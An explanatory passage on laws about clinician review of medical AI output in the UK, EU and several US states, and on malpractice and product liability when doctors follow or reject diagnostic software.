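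The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK version of the rule on automated decisions. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow more automated decisions than before but keep tight limits on those that use health data. Patients must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, challenge it and obtain human intervention. As in the EU, the rules don't require a clinician to approve every output in advance.

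The British regulations on medical radiation require a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure, including those for X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They assign such tasks to trained people, which makes it difficult for a hospital to leave the evaluation to software alone. The regulations don't cover photographs of skin, so they don't prevent DERM from discharging patients.

### State laws on clinicians and AI

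Texas has one of the clearest US requirements for clinicians to review AI output. Since September 2025, health practitioners there who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment, must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards in reviewing all records created with it. They must also tell patients that they use it. The review requirement applies whether or not treatment follows, but the law doesn't state that the review must come before a procedure.

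Since August 2025, Illinois has required a licensed professional to review and approve therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that AI produces for psychotherapy. California requires a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

California also limits how health insurers use AI. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. This law requires no similar review by a professional when software recommends an operation.

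### Whether review must come before an invasive procedure

None of these laws has a general rule that a person must review an AI output before an invasive procedure, but some require a person to examine particular kinds of evidence, which often has the same effect. US cytology rules require a pathologist to confirm abnormal cervical slides, and federal mammography rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. The British radiation rules offer similar protection for scans that use X-rays.

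Patients have less protection where no rule requires a specialist to review the software's output before treatment. A doctor must still decide whether to perform a catheter procedure, and a patient who is able to consent must normally agree to it. But the doctor can act on the software's reading of a heart tracing without a cardiologist examining the tracing first. Device rules may require the manufacturer to show that the software is accurate, but they don't ensure that the doctor checks its reading for an individual patient.

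A law requiring review before treatment would make more sense for planned operations than for emergencies such as heart attacks, where delay is dangerous. This is especially true of planned operations where the software's reading is the main evidence and nobody has confirmed the disease in a tissue sample.

### Liability for following or rejecting the software

In a US malpractice case, the main question is usually whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Following the software's advice is not a complete defence if a careful colleague would have noticed the error. Rejecting the advice isn't negligent merely because the advice turned out to be right. As AI becomes part of ordinary care, however, doctors may find it harder to justify ignoring its warnings.

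Experiments suggest how juries might judge doctors who use AI. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults accounts of a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice on a drug dose, after which the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but not for rejecting advice to give unusual care.

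Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge hypothetical cases in which a radiologist missed a finding on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had flagged it. Participants were less likely to side with the patient over a flagged bleed if they were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. They read short descriptions and didn't deliberate as a real jury would, so the percentages don't predict verdicts.

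The results still give radiologists a reason to accept AI flags that they consider wrong. In the GEMINI study, dismissing a flag that contradicted two radiologists was nearly always right, but a lawsuit would concern one of the few women who did have cancer, and the AI's warning would be in the record. A radiologist who recalled every flagged woman to avoid that risk would cause many needless tests. Hospitals could record the software's false-alarm rate with each flag, which would give a court some context and might reduce defensive recalls.

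Courts have decided few cases about modern diagnostic AI, so lawyers look to cases about older software. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) found 51 US court decisions on injuries in which software allegedly played a part. In one useful precedent, *Lowe v. Cerner*, the family of a patient who suffered brain damage after an operation argued that the hospital's ordering software had scheduled his oxygen monitoring to start the next morning instead of immediately. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to continue, so a company that designs ordering software can face a claim even when a clinician placed the order.

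US federal law blocks many state-law claims against makers of devices with full premarket approval. It generally gives makers much less protection if the FDA cleared their device because it was similar to an existing one, which is how most diagnostic AI reaches the market. A hospital can also be liable, for example if it ignores known faults or fails to train its staff.

The EU has made it easier to bring claims against software companies. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove. The Commission has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law still largely determines when a clinician or hospital is negligent. In the UK, patients treated by an NHS hospital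 usually sue the hospital trust. It is uncertain how far the UK's 1987 product liability law covers software supplied without a physical device.
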